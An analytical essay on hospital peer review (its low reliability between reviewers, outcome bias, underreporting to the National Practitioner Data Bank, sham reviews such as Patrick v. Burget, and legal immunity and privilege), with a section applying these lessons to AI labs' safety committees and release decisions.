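The invented pair is not much worse than real ones. Goldman's 1992 meta-analysis of peer assessments found an average weighted kappa of 0.31, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, which also cites a later review with results from 0.32 to 0.70. (A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale.)

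In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 doctors read the same 319 case reports. Each report described something that went wrong after a patient left hospital, and the doctors rated on a six-point scale whether medical care had caused it. The median kappa between two doctors was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The strictest doctor blamed the care in 68% of cases and the most lenient in 7%. The doctors unanimously cleared the care in seven cases and unanimously blamed it in none.

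Loyalty to colleagues is unlikely to explain this spread, since the hospitals were in Ontario and 24 of the 30 reviewers were American. The spread also did not depend on how long the reviewers had practised, whether they had reviewed cases before or whether anyone had sued them, though a study of only 30 reviewers could have missed modest effects. Short summaries may also produce more disagreement than full records would. Still, the study gives no reason to think that more senior reviewers would have solved the problem.

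Forster and colleagues also used a statistical model to infer the likely truth from the pattern of votes. It estimated that medical care had caused the harm in 46% of cases. An average reviewer recognised 64% of these and wrongly blamed the care in 17% of the others. From those figures one can work out how different voting rules would perform, assuming that reviewers make their mistakes independently:

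| Rule for blaming the care | Real cases caught | Blameless cases wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 64% | 17% | 77% |
| Any one of three | 95% | 43% | 66% |
| Two of three | 70% | 8% | 89% |
| All three | 26% | 0.5% | 98% |

Forster and colleagues conclude that at least three reviewers must agree before anyone can be 95% sure that care caused the harm. Whether to require that much agreement depends on whether it is worse to blame a doctor wrongly or to miss a danger. The standard is sensible for ending a doctor's career but would be poor for noticing danger, because three average reviewers would unanimously identify only about a quarter of the real cases.

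### How many reviewers does a sound verdict need?

Reviewers are more consistent where medicine has clear standards. In *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), 12 reviewers made 496 reviews of 70 patients' records from 26 US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sites. The reliability of a single review was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where the evidence on good treatment is strong. It was between 0.16 and 0.26 for chronic lung disease and a group of short-term illnesses, where the evidence is weaker.

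In *Profiling quality of care*, reliability means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between patients' care. For high blood pressure, the ratings had a total variance of 1.62. Differences between records accounted for 0.75, differences in reviewers' strictness for 0.15, and noise for 0.72. Reliability was therefore 0.75 divided by 1.62, or 0.46. For the short-term illnesses, the total variance was the same, but differences between records accounted for only 0.26, so reliability was 0.16.

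Hofer and colleagues found that clear standards helped reviewers tell good care from bad in more of the records, but the reviewers were as inconsistent and as biased as before.

Averaging several opinions helps, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers when a single reviewer has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

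With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.46, four reviewers reach 0.77 and five reach 0.81 (2.30 divided by 2.84), which passes 0.8, a common benchmark for decisions that matter. The number of reviewers needed rises fast where standards are weaker.

| Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of five, averaged | Reviewers needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (diabetes, high blood pressure) | 0.81 | 5 |
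| 0.26 (chronic lung disease) | 0.64 | 12 |
| 0.16 (short-term illnesses) | 0.49 | 21 |

Few hospitals could spare 21 doctors to review a case of pneumonia.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that one reviewer's error tells you nothing about the next one's. Colleagues often break this assumption. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *c*, averaging *k* of them leaves this share of a single reviewer's error variance:

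(1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*) / *k*

With five reviewers and no correlation, the share of error variance that remains is 0.2, so averaging removes 80%. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is (1 + 2) / 5 = 0.6, so averaging removes only 40%, which is less than two independent reviewers would remove. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation helps little, since even a hundred would remove just under 50%.

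Shared errors also make a committee look better than it is. Suppose 46% of the variation in reviewers' ratings reflects real quality and 54% is error, half of it common to all reviewers. Any two reviewers' ratings would then correlate at 0.73, which would look impressively consistent. But the average of five reviewers' ratings would have a true reliability of only 0.59, compared with 0.81 if their errors were independent.

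Discussion can create this false consistency. In an experiment published in 2000, 13 doctors made 741 reviews of the records of hospital patients with dangerous laboratory results, such as very low potassium. They first judged separately whether medical care had caused the problem, then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the record again. Agreement within the pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.71. But doctors from different pairs agreed little more than before, so discussion had mostly brought partners closer to each other's views, not to a view that other doctors would share.

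People who work for one employer can make the same error for many reasons. They read the same summary by the same person and hear about the same tests. The employer hired them for similar qualities and trained them in its own methods. They have seen the same shortcuts go unpunished and come to see them as normal, and the same unwelcome conclusion would hurt them all. Training alone can produce shared errors. *Peer review of the quality of care*, a study of the care of frail old people in Minnesota, found systematic bias from reviewers' professional training as well as from the individual reviewers. Adding reviewers from other hospitals or specialties can help only to the extent that they don't share the insiders' errors.

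Committees have an advantage over single reviewers that the formulas leave out, which is that anonymity within the group can make members more honest. GAO's *VA Health Care* (1995), an audit of six veterans' hospitals by the investigative arm of Congress, describes a hospital that replaced single reviewers with a committee. In its first five months, the committee gave more of the worst ratings than individual reviewers had given in the whole previous year. At another hospital, adverse ratings rose by more than 60% after the same change. Committee members told the auditors that anonymity within the group let them be honest. The increases suggest that reviewers had been holding back when a rating was attributed to one person, though they do not prove that the committees were more accurate.

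### A bad outcome changes the verdict

Knowing how a case ended is another source of shared error, and it affects independent outsiders as well as colleagues. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had led to an injury. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the injury, making a temporary one permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the cases at random between two sets and had 112 practising anaesthetists judge the care without knowing the study's purpose. The cases covered eight recognised classes of anaesthetic complication, so the result does not depend on one kind of accident.

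The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was clear in 15 of the 21 pairs. The care was the same in both versions, so the anaesthetists' actions cannot explain the difference.

Outcome bias leads reviewers to condemn reasonable care that ended badly and to excuse careless work when the patient was lucky. GAO suggested that written practice guidelines would help by giving reviewers a standard other than the outcome, but it also cited an expert who doubted that guidelines could cover every exception.

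### Do review findings track the quality of a hospital?

If peer review picks out poor care, hospitals whose reviewers find more of it should tend to do worse on other measures of quality. Ryder, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality*, tested this in 136 medical centres of the Veterans Health Administration. Reviewers there place each case at one of three levels. Level 1 means that most experienced, competent clinicians would have managed the case in a similar way, level 2 that they might have managed it differently, and level 3 that they would have managed it differently. Ryder and colleagues compared each centre's share of level 2 and 3 cases with six measures of quality, including death rates, avoidable admissions and surgical complications.

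The share of adverse findings ranged from 3.5% in one centre to nearly 70% in another. This share had no significant relationship with five of the six measures. Contrary to what one would expect, centres with more adverse findings did slightly better on the sixth, a score for how well staff followed recommended steps in inpatient care (a correlation of 0.20). With six measures tested, one weak correlation could easily be chance.

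The best predictor of a centre's findings was its own findings the year before. The correlation was 0.59, so the previous year's findings account for about 35% of the variation between centres. Ryder and colleagues suspect that some committees are habitually strict and others habitually lenient, regardless of the cases they review. We would expect the same pattern if members of a committee tended to make the same errors.

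There are other possible explanations. A centre that refers only its most worrying cases to reviewers will have a high share of adverse findings, and centres reviewed anywhere from 39 to 1,094 cases per 100,000 patient encounters. Reviewers also judge individual doctors, whose failings may be too few to change a whole hospital's score. The centres reported their own figures, and the study compared them at a single point in time, so it could not show whether a strict committee leads to better care later. But the VA trains its reviewers and standardises how cases reach them, which should have made its centres more alike than hospitals in general. *Beyond Compliance*, an article on peer review across health systems, reports mixed evidence that such review improves care.

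### What hospitals do with an adverse finding

At the six veterans' hospitals, GAO's auditors followed 50 cases that reviewers had rated level 3, the worst rating. Each case had gone to the head of the doctor's department, who decided what to do.

| Response | Cases |
|---|---|
| Discussion, with no details on record | 32 |
| Change of policy or procedure | 8 |
| Counselling of the doctor | 6 |
| No action | 4 |

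Only 14 of the 50 cases had evidence that anyone had acted on the finding. Some of the 32 discussions may have been the right response, since one frank conversation can change how a doctor works. Without notes, nobody could tell whether a doctor had already had the same conversation before. The four department heads who took no action did not record their reasons. The reviewers had no power to insist on action, because VA rules treated these reviews as confidential and barred their use in disciplinary proceedings. Management had to begin a separate investigation to discipline a doctor.

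Bob Wachter, a doctor at the University of California's medical centre in San Francisco, describes this reluctance from the inside in Society of Hospital Medicine's *Is Hospital Peer Review a Sham?* (2009). (By "sham" he means a toothless process, not an attack on a critic.) Doctors feel loyal to one another, he writes, know how many years of work a colleague stands to lose, and are bad at confrontation. Committees therefore send someone to "have a chat" with the doctor in question, or ask another doctor to keep an eye on them. Fear of lawsuits adds to the reluctance, despite immunity under federal law. But Wachter also reports that over the previous five years his hospital had withdrawn clinical privileges in several cases that he believes it would have tolerated a decade earlier.

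### The National Practitioner Data Bank

The US Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) in 1986 so that a doctor disciplined at one hospital could not move to another without the new hospital finding out. A hospital must file a report when its review adversely affects a doctor's clinical privileges for more than 30 days. An NPDB newsletter gives the example of a 90-day suspension for unprofessional conduct. Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies for clinical privileges and every two years afterwards, but the public cannot look up a named doctor. *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt* (2025), a federal court opinion, describes the data bank as primarily an alert system, in which a report prompts the next hospital to look more closely.

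Hospitals have filed far fewer reports with the data bank than predicted. Before it opened in September 1990, the Public Health Service expected hospitals to file 5,000 reports a year, and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a 2009 report by Levine and Wolfe for the consumer group Public Citizen, puts the actual average at 650 a year. Of 5,823 hospitals, 2,845 (49%) had never reported a doctor by the end of 2007.

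The American Hospital Association replied that the number of reports does not show whether patients are in danger and that hospitals work in many other ways to improve care, according to Good Morning America. The objection is reasonable, because a small rural hospital may go many years without a case serious enough to report, and a hospital that spots a struggling surgeon early may retrain them without restricting their practice. The forecasts could also have been wrong.

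Singh's *National Practitioner Data Bank* found that a hospital's size and location, along with the way its executives make decisions, help explain how much it reports. But small hospitals probably don't account for the whole pattern. The 11,221 reports filed by the end of 2007 average about 1.9 per hospital, and if they had been distributed at random, only about 15% of hospitals would have had none. An earlier study that Levine and Wolfe cite found that, even among hospitals that did report, the rate varied from 0.4 to 52 actions per 100,000 admissions. The consensus report from a 1996 federal conference on the subject, which included the American Hospital Association, called the number of reports unreasonably low for hospitals that were pursuing peer review effectively.

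There is also direct evidence that hospitals avoid reporting. Levine and Wolfe report that some hospitals imposed penalties of fewer than 31 days, just short of the length that must be reported, and that others had the doctor take a "leave of absence" instead. GAO had found a related gap at the VA, whose rules required a malpractice payment to be reported to the data bank only if a review panel concluded that the care was substandard and the hospital's director agreed. In each case, the people with a reason to avoid a report also controlled whether one was required. They also ran little risk of punishment. A hospital that persistently fails to report can lose its immunity for three years, but as of November 2008 the government had never imposed that penalty.

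Some doctors defend the reluctance to report. Wachter relays the objection of one emergency doctor, who called the data bank unjust because it leaves out the details of each case. A dirty joke in the operating theatre and the molestation of a patient can both appear as "sexual impropriety". If the only formal penalty follows a doctor for life, reviewers will hesitate to use it for anything less than a disaster.

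Public Citizen's counts are nearly two decades old, so 650 a year may not be the current rate. Anyone could update the comparison with NPDB's *Data Analysis Tool*, which has adverse action reports up to 30 June 2026.

### Do doctors who bring in more money get easier treatment?

Many doctors believe that hospital reviewers judge colleagues accurately and act on what they find, but the evidence is thin. In 2004 the American College of Physician Executives surveyed more than 1,600 doctors in management about colleagues who behaved badly, for example by screaming at nurses. *Staff less tolerant of rude doctors* (Adams, 2004) reported that nearly 40% of them said doctors who generate high revenue get more lenient treatment, and *Poll Results* (Weber, 2004) reported that 61% disagreed. Among executives whose hospital had a written code of behaviour, 46% said the hospital applied it uniformly and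 46% said it did so selectively. One respondent believed they had been fired for trying to discipline a small group of high-revenue doctors.

These opinions come from people who often ran the disciplinary process themselves, so some may have been unwilling to admit favouritism. The opinions also concern rudeness, not surgical skill. *A Systems Approach to Disruptive Behavior in Physicians* likewise says that fear of losing "high producers" has often muted criticism. In a later survey of doctors, reported in Medical Ethics Advisor's *More Physicians See Colleagues Behaving Badly*, 68% said colleagues never faced discipline for bad behaviour even when someone reported it. That suggests general leniency but doesn't show that revenue causes it. An experiment like the one by Caplan and colleagues could test whether it does, by giving reviewers identical cases and changing only how much the doctor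 earned for the hospital.

The clearest case is Redding Medical Center in California, where two doctors carried out unnecessary heart operations on hundreds of patients between 1992 and 2002. According to Levine and Wolfe, the hospital did not review its cardiac programme because of one doctor's prestige and the revenue from the surgery. State inspectors and the Joint Commission noticed that the hospital's peer review was deficient, but nobody followed this up. Because the cases never reached a reviewer, the system would have failed even if its reviewers had been unbiased and willing to act.

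### Judging a model before anything has gone wrong

An AI lab's safety committee reviews work that is closer to the cases on which hospital reviewers agreed least. Medicine has had decades to learn what good diabetes care looks like, while labs are still working out what counts as an adequate safeguard. Suppose a single lab reviewer had a reliability of 0.2, which is within the range Hofer and colleagues found for medical conditions with weaker evidence. Five independent reviewers together would reach 0.56, but the true figure would be lower if they had all relied on one briefing from management. These figures extrapolate from reviews of patients' records to reviews of AI models, so the real reliability could be higher or lower.

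A lab could test whether its committee members agree by having each of them rate the same safeguards report in writing before they meet. A report covers several dangerous abilities and several protections, so even one release would yield a useful set of comparisons. The members would have to rate the report before discussing it, because the experiment with paired doctors shows how much agreement discussion can create. The board could also use these first ratings to see disagreement that a unanimous recommendation would hide.

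Voting rules deserve the same attention. A committee that stops a release only when every member thinks the model is dangerous will rarely stop a harmless one, but it may miss most of the dangerous ones. Requiring unanimity to *approve* a release catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones.

A committee reviewing a model before release has an advantage over hospital reviewers because it doesn't yet know the outcome, so the outcome can't bias its judgment. That bias can return when the committee reviews past decisions. If a lab released its last model with weak safeguards and no harm followed, members may remember the safeguards as adequate and accept the same ones again. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, they may condemn a decision that was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A written record of what each member knew and predicted when the decision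 was made would let them judge it separately from its outcome.

A lab that had to disclose only formal decisions to halt a release would have a reason to settle concerns earlier and more quietly, by moving a launch date or narrowing a test, much as some hospitals preferred 30-day suspensions. Lesser measures are often the right ones, but unless someone records what the committee asked for and what leadership did, an informal fix will later look the same as a warning that leadership ignored.

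## How is hospital peer review used to punish doctors?

A sham peer review serves some purpose other than the quality of care. The American Medical Association's *Transparency and Accountability of Hospitals and Hospital Systems* (2024) lists politics, economic gain and personal vendettas among the possible motives.

A review is a sham because of its motive, so the charge may still be true. A surgeon's rivals might bring a charge over a real mistake that they would have overlooked in a friend. An outsider therefore can't rule out a sham just by confirming that the charge is accurate.

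### How a review becomes a punishment

The simplest method is to choose which cases go to review. Any doctor with a long enough record has some charts that a reviewer would criticise, if only by mistake. In the study by Forster and colleagues, an average reviewer wrongly blamed the care in 17% of blameless cases. If someone picked 14 blameless charts from one surgeon's files and had a single reviewer read each of them, the chance of at least one adverse finding would be 93% (1 − 0.83¹⁴), assuming the reviewers' errors were independent. A few mistaken findings can pass for a pattern unless the hospital reviews all its surgeons the same way and sees that this one is ordinary.

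Some reviewers may also compete with the doctor for patients. In a hospital that employs its doctors, the reviewers may instead answer to the managers who made the complaint. The American Medical Association says this is why review committees are typically not independent. It adds that the usual targets are doctors in independent practice, newcomers without allies, and doctors who perform new or unusual procedures.

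A hospital can also suspend a doctor's clinical privileges before any hearing, in what is called a summary suspension. It needs this power for emergencies, such as a surgeon who turns up drunk. But the doctor loses work and reputation at once and can answer the charge only later. In May 2008 University Medical Center of Southern Nevada suspended Dr. Chudacoff without notice, then reported him to the National Practitioner Data Bank as a risk to patients. He sued, a federal court held that the hospital had violated his right to due process, and the two sides settled. The same hospital also suspended an anaesthetist, Charles Williams, who waited six years before a jury awarded him $8.8 million.

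The data bank report then follows the doctor to other hospitals. Welsh, Kirby and colleagues (2021), in *2020 ACS Governors survey*, warn that moving to another hospital during an investigation can itself trigger a report. More than 12% of the senior surgeons they surveyed said that hospitals seldom or never tell doctors they are under investigation. A doctor could therefore take a new job without knowing about the investigation and end up with a damaging record.

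### Patrick v. Burget

The best-known American case began in Astoria, Oregon, a town of about 10,000 people with one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff worked for a private practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, joined the clinic in 1972. A year later the partners offered him a partnership, but he thought the clinic had paid him too little for the income he brought in, and he opened a competing practice instead.

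The clinic's doctors then sent Patrick almost no patients. According to *Patrick v. Burget* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1986), when the clinic had no general surgeon of its own, they sent patients to hospitals 50 or more miles away. They also refused to cover for Patrick when he was out of town, while criticising him for having inadequate cover.

In 1979 Patrick operated on an accident victim and left for the weekend, putting his associate, James Weber, in charge. Weber was leaving for Chicago on Sunday morning, and a general practitioner was to watch the patient from then until Patrick returned that afternoon. When the patient got worse, nobody called Patrick, who was a 90-minute drive away. The general practitioner asked Gary Boelling, a partner at the clinic, for help. Boelling refused, saying he had bailed Patrick out enough, and later wrote to the hospital to complain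 about how Weber had handled the case.

The hospital's executive committee sent the 1979 case and 14 other charts, some for patients who were not Patrick's, to the state Board of Medical Examiners, which licenses doctors. Another clinic partner, Franklin Russell, chaired the committee that investigated for the board. Russell told Patrick that he would stay out of the discussion because of a conflict of interest, but he then briefed the whole board and drafted its letter of reprimand. The investigators had assured Patrick that they were reviewing only the 1979 case, yet the letter cited all 15 charts. The board retracted the letter after Patrick went to court.

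Two years later Richard Harris, a surgeon at the clinic, asked the hospital to review Patrick's clinical privileges, and the executive committee recommended ending them. Patrick demanded a hearing. Boelling, who had made the original complaint, chaired the five-member panel. Patrick asked the members to testify about any personal bias against him, and they refused. He resigned before they reached a decision.

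The clinic's partners stood to gain Patrick's patients. A surgeon in Astoria could hardly work without access to its only hospital. Patrick's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the clinic had ties to three-quarters of the doctors in the area. The partners' treatment of Weber also suggests that they cared more about competition than competence. They attacked him while he worked for Patrick and invited him to join the clinic as soon as he left.

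Patrick sued under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. The judge told the jurors to find for Patrick only if the partners had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. They found for him and awarded $650,000, which the judge tripled, as the law requires.

The appeals court threw out that award in 1986. It found substantial evidence that the partners had acted in bad faith and called their conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional". But it held that they were immune from the antitrust claims because Oregon actively supervised hospital peer review.

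In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed, because they found no state body that actually supervised peer review decisions. The state health department could make a hospital adopt review procedures, but neither it nor the licensing board could overturn a result. Oregon's courts might not hear such a case at all, and if they did, they would check only that the procedure was reasonable and that some evidence supported the outcome. The case then went back to the trial court. Congress had given reviewers immunity in a 1986 law, but it came too late to cover these events.

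Patrick admitted to the board that its criticism of the 1979 case was justified. But there was also a good deal of testimony that he was a good surgeon, and he had no trouble with the doctors at the next nearest hospital. The jury had to decide only what the partners had intended, not how good he was. The partners had used a real lapse to start a much wider attack.

### When the doctor has raised a safety concern

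A hospital can use peer review to silence a critic as well as a competitor. The American Medical Association describes a Black specialist who had practised in a rural community for 25 years and built a successful outpatient clinic there. She warned that gaps in specialist cover and nursing at the local hospital were endangering high-risk patients. The hospital's peer review committee then began investigating her based on nurses' complaints, which the association calls retaliatory. She had to spend time and money defending herself to avoid a data bank report that could have ended her career.

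This account is weaker evidence than Patrick's case, in which a jury heard both sides. It doesn't name the doctor or the hospital, or include the hospital's reply. But it does show why peer review is effective retaliation. Once a hospital has labelled a critic incompetent or disruptive, other people have a reason to dismiss the original warning.

Reviewers can be punished too. A review of one doctor's case may expose a fault in the hospital's systems, and the American Medical Association says some doctors avoid serving as reviewers because they fear the hospital will retaliate against them for such a finding. The fear is greater where one hospital dominates the area, since a doctor who falls out with it may have nowhere else nearby to work.

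### How common are sham reviews?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often hospital peer review is used to punish doctors. Lawson and Boyd (2018) wrote in *How broad are state physician health program descriptions of physician impairment?* that unfair reviews of doctors accused of being impaired, for example by addiction or mental illness, had "never been studied systematically". Data on sham reviews of doctors in general were still limited in late 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *More than half of physicians fear peer review misuse, survey finds*.

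In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, Moore, Zhan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 152 surgeons about anonymous reports from hospital staff and about focused evaluations, the closer of the two checks that accreditation requires. Of the roughly 120 who answered the main questions, 62% said that hospitals applied the process inconsistently, and only 28% said they always learned when someone had filed a report about them. Many also described effects on patients, with 57% saying they now avoided complex cases.

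We can't use these percentages to estimate how common the problems are among surgeons in general. One investigator sent the survey to surgeons in a personal email archive. The team also posted it on LinkedIn, on a radiology website and in a chat group for spine surgeons, and let people pass it on, so nobody knows how many surgeons saw it and didn't respond. Surgeons with a grievance also had more reason to answer its 29 questions.

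An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 surgeons see a survey, and 100 of them have experienced inconsistent treatment. If 60% of those 100 respond but only 4% of the other 900 do, the survey gets 60 + 36 = 96 responses. Inconsistent treatment would then appear in 62.5% of responses, although the true rate is 10%.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons who felt targeted may have been more likely to respond, but point out that surgeons who had never been reported gave largely similar answers. About 54% of the never-reported surgeons called the system unfair, compared with 69% of those who had been reported. However, only 28 never-reported surgeons answered that question, and they had also chosen to respond.

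Self-selection is a much smaller problem in the survey by Welsh and colleagues, because 272 of the 282 governors of the American College of Surgeons replied. Of these, 9% said they "usually or always" witnessed abuse of peer review in the previous five years, and 54% said they never had. The 9% is not a rate of sham reviews, because several governors could have known of the same case and one governor could have seen several. Governors are also senior surgeons, who may be less exposed to abuse than their juniors and more likely to have run reviews. Among leaders of the college's association for surgeons under 45, 18% said they had witnessed abuse.

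More doctors fear abusive peer review than have experienced it. *How physicians feel about peer reviews*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2024 Medscape survey of 1,023 doctors. It found that 56% worried that someone could use peer review to punish them, although 79% had never been through a review.

Accused doctors also have reasons to call a fair review a sham. They could lose their livelihood, and it is easier to believe that colleagues are malicious than that one's own work is dangerous. Roland Chalifoux lost his Texas medical licence in 2004, after incidents that included a patient's death. The next year he wrote an article on sham peer review, which Moore and colleagues cite. He considers the decision in his own case a sham, while the state board said that nothing less would adequately protect the public. Nancy Nielsen, then an officer of the American Medical Association, told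 American Medical News (2005) that reviewers generally follow the rule of impartiality.

Doctors rarely prove in court that a peer review was a sham, and hospitals win most cases. But federal law puts the burden of proof on the doctor, who seldom has access to tangible evidence of malice, and doctors who resign or settle may never get a judgment. Still, some doctors who sue and lose had fair reviews. The number of sham reviews could therefore be far lower than the number of complaints and far higher than the number of doctors' court victories.

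A better study would take a random sample of peer reviews from many hospitals. Independent doctors would read the accused doctors' charts mixed with charts from unaccused colleagues, without knowing which were which. If the care looked equally good in both sets, the hospitals had probably singled out the accused doctors for some other reason. Such a study could detect selective reviews but could not prove the motive behind any one of them, and it would need confidential hospital records.

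### Four conditions that make abuse easy

The hospital cases suggest that four conditions make a sham review easy to carry out, whether or not such reviews are common. All four can exist at an AI lab, where the review might be a performance assessment or a security investigation.

When hospital peer review is used to punish a doctor, the same people accuse and judge. Boelling complained about the 1979 case and then chaired the hearing on Patrick's future. An AI lab would have the same problem if a manager embarrassed by a finding could open an investigation of the person who made it, choose the investigators and decide the outcome. Having another manager decide would help little if both managers reported to the same executive.

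Vague rules let an accuser find fault with almost anyone. Lawson and Boyd took 25 warning signs of impairment from the websites of state programmes for troubled doctors, including a "disorganized schedule" and "low or elevated self-esteem", and asked 199 people in ordinary full-time jobs whether the signs applied to them. With narrow wording, 71% said at least one did. With broad wording, the figure was 97%, and the typical person matched 10 of the 25. A lab's rule against "poor judgement" or mishandling confidential information could apply to just as many people. An accusation under such a rule can be checked by asking how many other employees did the same thing and what happened to them.

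Doctors who can't see the evidence against them will struggle to correct mistakes in it or expose malicious claims. Once Patrick saw the list of charts, he could point out that some of the patients weren't his. In the survey by Welsh and colleagues, 15% of governors said that accused doctors seldom or never receive the information relevant to their case. Even if nobody would serve as a reviewer without confidentiality, as many doctors argue, a hospital can keep a case from the public and still show the evidence to the accused. An AI lab can do the same, particularly when the evidence concerns the employee's own work.

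The last condition is the lack of an outside appeal. Patrick could ask for a hearing, but only inside the hospital, and no state body could reverse the result on its merits. An employee's appeal to the lab's chief executive has the same weakness if the finding threatened a release the chief executive wanted. Someone outside leadership would need the power to examine the evidence and reinstate the employee, because a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still punish the wrong person.

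## Does legal protection make reviewers more candid?

Lawmakers expected hospital reviewers to be more candid if they had immunity from damages and peer review privilege, which keeps their records out of court. There is little evidence that these protections have had that effect. In a comparison of state laws, hospitals reported fewer disciplinary actions where the protections were stronger. A well-known account of Florida doctors falling silent after they lost their secrecy contains no figures.

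Immunity protects a reviewer from paying damages if a colleague sues, but her frank remarks about the colleague may still be read out in court unless she also has privilege, which lets her keep them secret. A reviewer with only privilege could still have to pay damages.

### Immunity and its four conditions

In the 1980s Congress concluded that the threat of damages, including the tripled damages available in antitrust cases like Patrick v. Burget, was discouraging doctors from reviewing one another. It responded with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which also created the National Practitioner Data Bank. As Benson, Benson and Stein (2016), in *Hospital Quality Improvement*, explain, the Act protects hospitals and reviewers from damages if their action against a doctor meets four conditions:

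- They reasonably believed that it would further the quality of health care.
- They made a reasonable effort to find out the facts.
- They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or some other procedure that was fair in the circumstances.
- They reasonably believed that the facts they had found justified it.

Courts presume that a review met these conditions, so the doctor has to prove that it did not. According to *State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow, 1999), Congress first considered protecting anyone who acted in good faith. It chose "reasonable belief" instead because testing the reviewers' state of mind might be unfair to the accused doctor. But several federal appeals courts have held that bad faith is irrelevant if a review meets the four conditions. A department chief who wants to get rid of a critic can therefore keep his immunity, as long as a reasonable reviewer could have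 taken the same view of the case.

The Act does not cover civil rights claims, and a court can still order a hospital to restore a doctor's clinical privileges. The Act also requires that no one who judges the doctor at the hearing be a direct economic competitor, which would have ruled out the panel that Patrick faced. However, Benson and colleagues point out that a competitor may still testify for the hospital or present the case against the doctor.

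The federal peer review law protects reviewers from damages, but doctors can still sue them. LSU Law's *The Federal Peer Review Law* explains that a doctor who can afford a lawyer may win a jury verdict and then have the judge throw out the award. Poliner v. Texas Health Systems ended in much this way. A Dallas hospital restricted the work of Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist, for less than a month while colleagues reviewed his cases, and then suspended him for longer. He said he had accepted the first restriction only because the hospital threatened to suspend him if he refused. A jury awarded him more than $360 million, mostly for defamation, and the trial judge cut this to about $33 million. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the award because the restriction met the law's conditions for immunity, whether or not the reviewers had acted from malice.

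By 2011 doctors had persuaded courts to set aside immunity in 17 of 133 challenges, or 13%, according to a lawyer's conference talk that Benson and colleagues cite. This suggests that a reviewer who follows the procedure has little reason to fear paying damages, though it does not show how many of the other 116 reviews were fair. LSU Law's *Potential Adverse Impacts* advises accused doctors to hold clinical privileges at more than one hospital, but warns that a data bank report may make this precaution useless.

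### Secrecy under state and federal law

State laws are the main source of secrecy for reviewers' records, because the 1986 Act does not provide it. Benson and colleagues count some form of peer review privilege in every state except New Jersey, and find that 40 states also restrict the release of reviewers' information outside court, for example to a newspaper. Idaho's law, which appears in Butler Snow's *A Fifty State Survey of the Medical Peer Review Privilege*, bars the use of peer review records in any court or administrative body "for any purpose whatsoever", with limited exceptions. Other states are less strict. *Rethinking Peer Review* (Moore, Pichert and colleagues, 2006) cites a count of 17 states that let a doctor see the records when challenging a disciplinary decision.

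Most federal courts have refused to recognise the privilege. *Odd Man Out* (Kels, 2013) describes three appeals courts that rejected it in disputes over whether the review itself was proper and fair. In such disputes the review is the alleged wrong, so keeping its records secret could make the wrong impossible to prove. A few federal trial judges have accepted the privilege in malpractice cases, because the operation the patient is suing over happened before the review and left its own evidence.

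Kels argues that such gaps undermine the protection because doctors can't predict whether their remarks will stay secret. A surgeon who criticises a colleague in a committee meeting doesn't know whether the case will lead to a state malpractice suit, where privilege would probably apply, or a federal discrimination suit, where it probably would not.

Congress created a narrower federal privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The law lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to a "patient safety organization", which collects such data and recommends ways to prevent errors. The organisation may be independent or part of a hospital chain. According to *Peer Review Is Threatened, but (P)So What* (Arnold, 2013), material prepared for this purpose becomes "patient safety work product", which litigants can't obtain and professional disciplinary bodies can't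 use as evidence. Patients' medical records and billing information do not qualify, nor does information that exists separately from the reporting system. The privilege can therefore cover a surgeon's account of what went wrong, but not the chart of the operation.

### The argument that reviewers need secrecy

Williams (2016), in *Save Thousands of Lives Every Year*, defends peer review privilege with an invented case. Six-year-old Hannah dies after a routine tonsillectomy. At a confidential meeting, her doctors explain that the anaesthetic was mixed wrongly and she received 100 times the recommended dose. The hospital changes its procedure so that the mistake can't happen again. A year later, Hannah's parents sue and demand a record of everything the doctors said. Williams argues that if courts hand over such records, other doctors will stop admitting mistakes, hospitals will stop finding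 the causes, and more patients will die. He thinks those patients' lives matter more than a few patients' chances of compensation.

This reasoning has influenced courts since at least 1970, when a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled in Bredice v. Doctors Hospital that a patient's family could not have the minutes of a hospital's review. As Kels recounts, the judge wanted the "flow of ideas and advice" among doctors to continue, but would have released the minutes in a case of exceptional necessity.

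Williams offers much less evidence about how many lives the privilege saves. He cites estimates that preventable errors kill between 98,000 and 400,000 American hospital patients a year, and blames tens of thousands of deaths on courts, legislatures and voters who have weakened the privilege. But those estimates cover deaths from errors of every kind and do not compare hospitals with and without the privilege.

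His example also leaves out a middle course. Hannah's parents want to know why she died, and the hospital could tell them about the dose while a court refused to admit the doctors' own words as evidence. The doctors would be less afraid to speak, although some fear would remain because the parents might use what they learned to sue.

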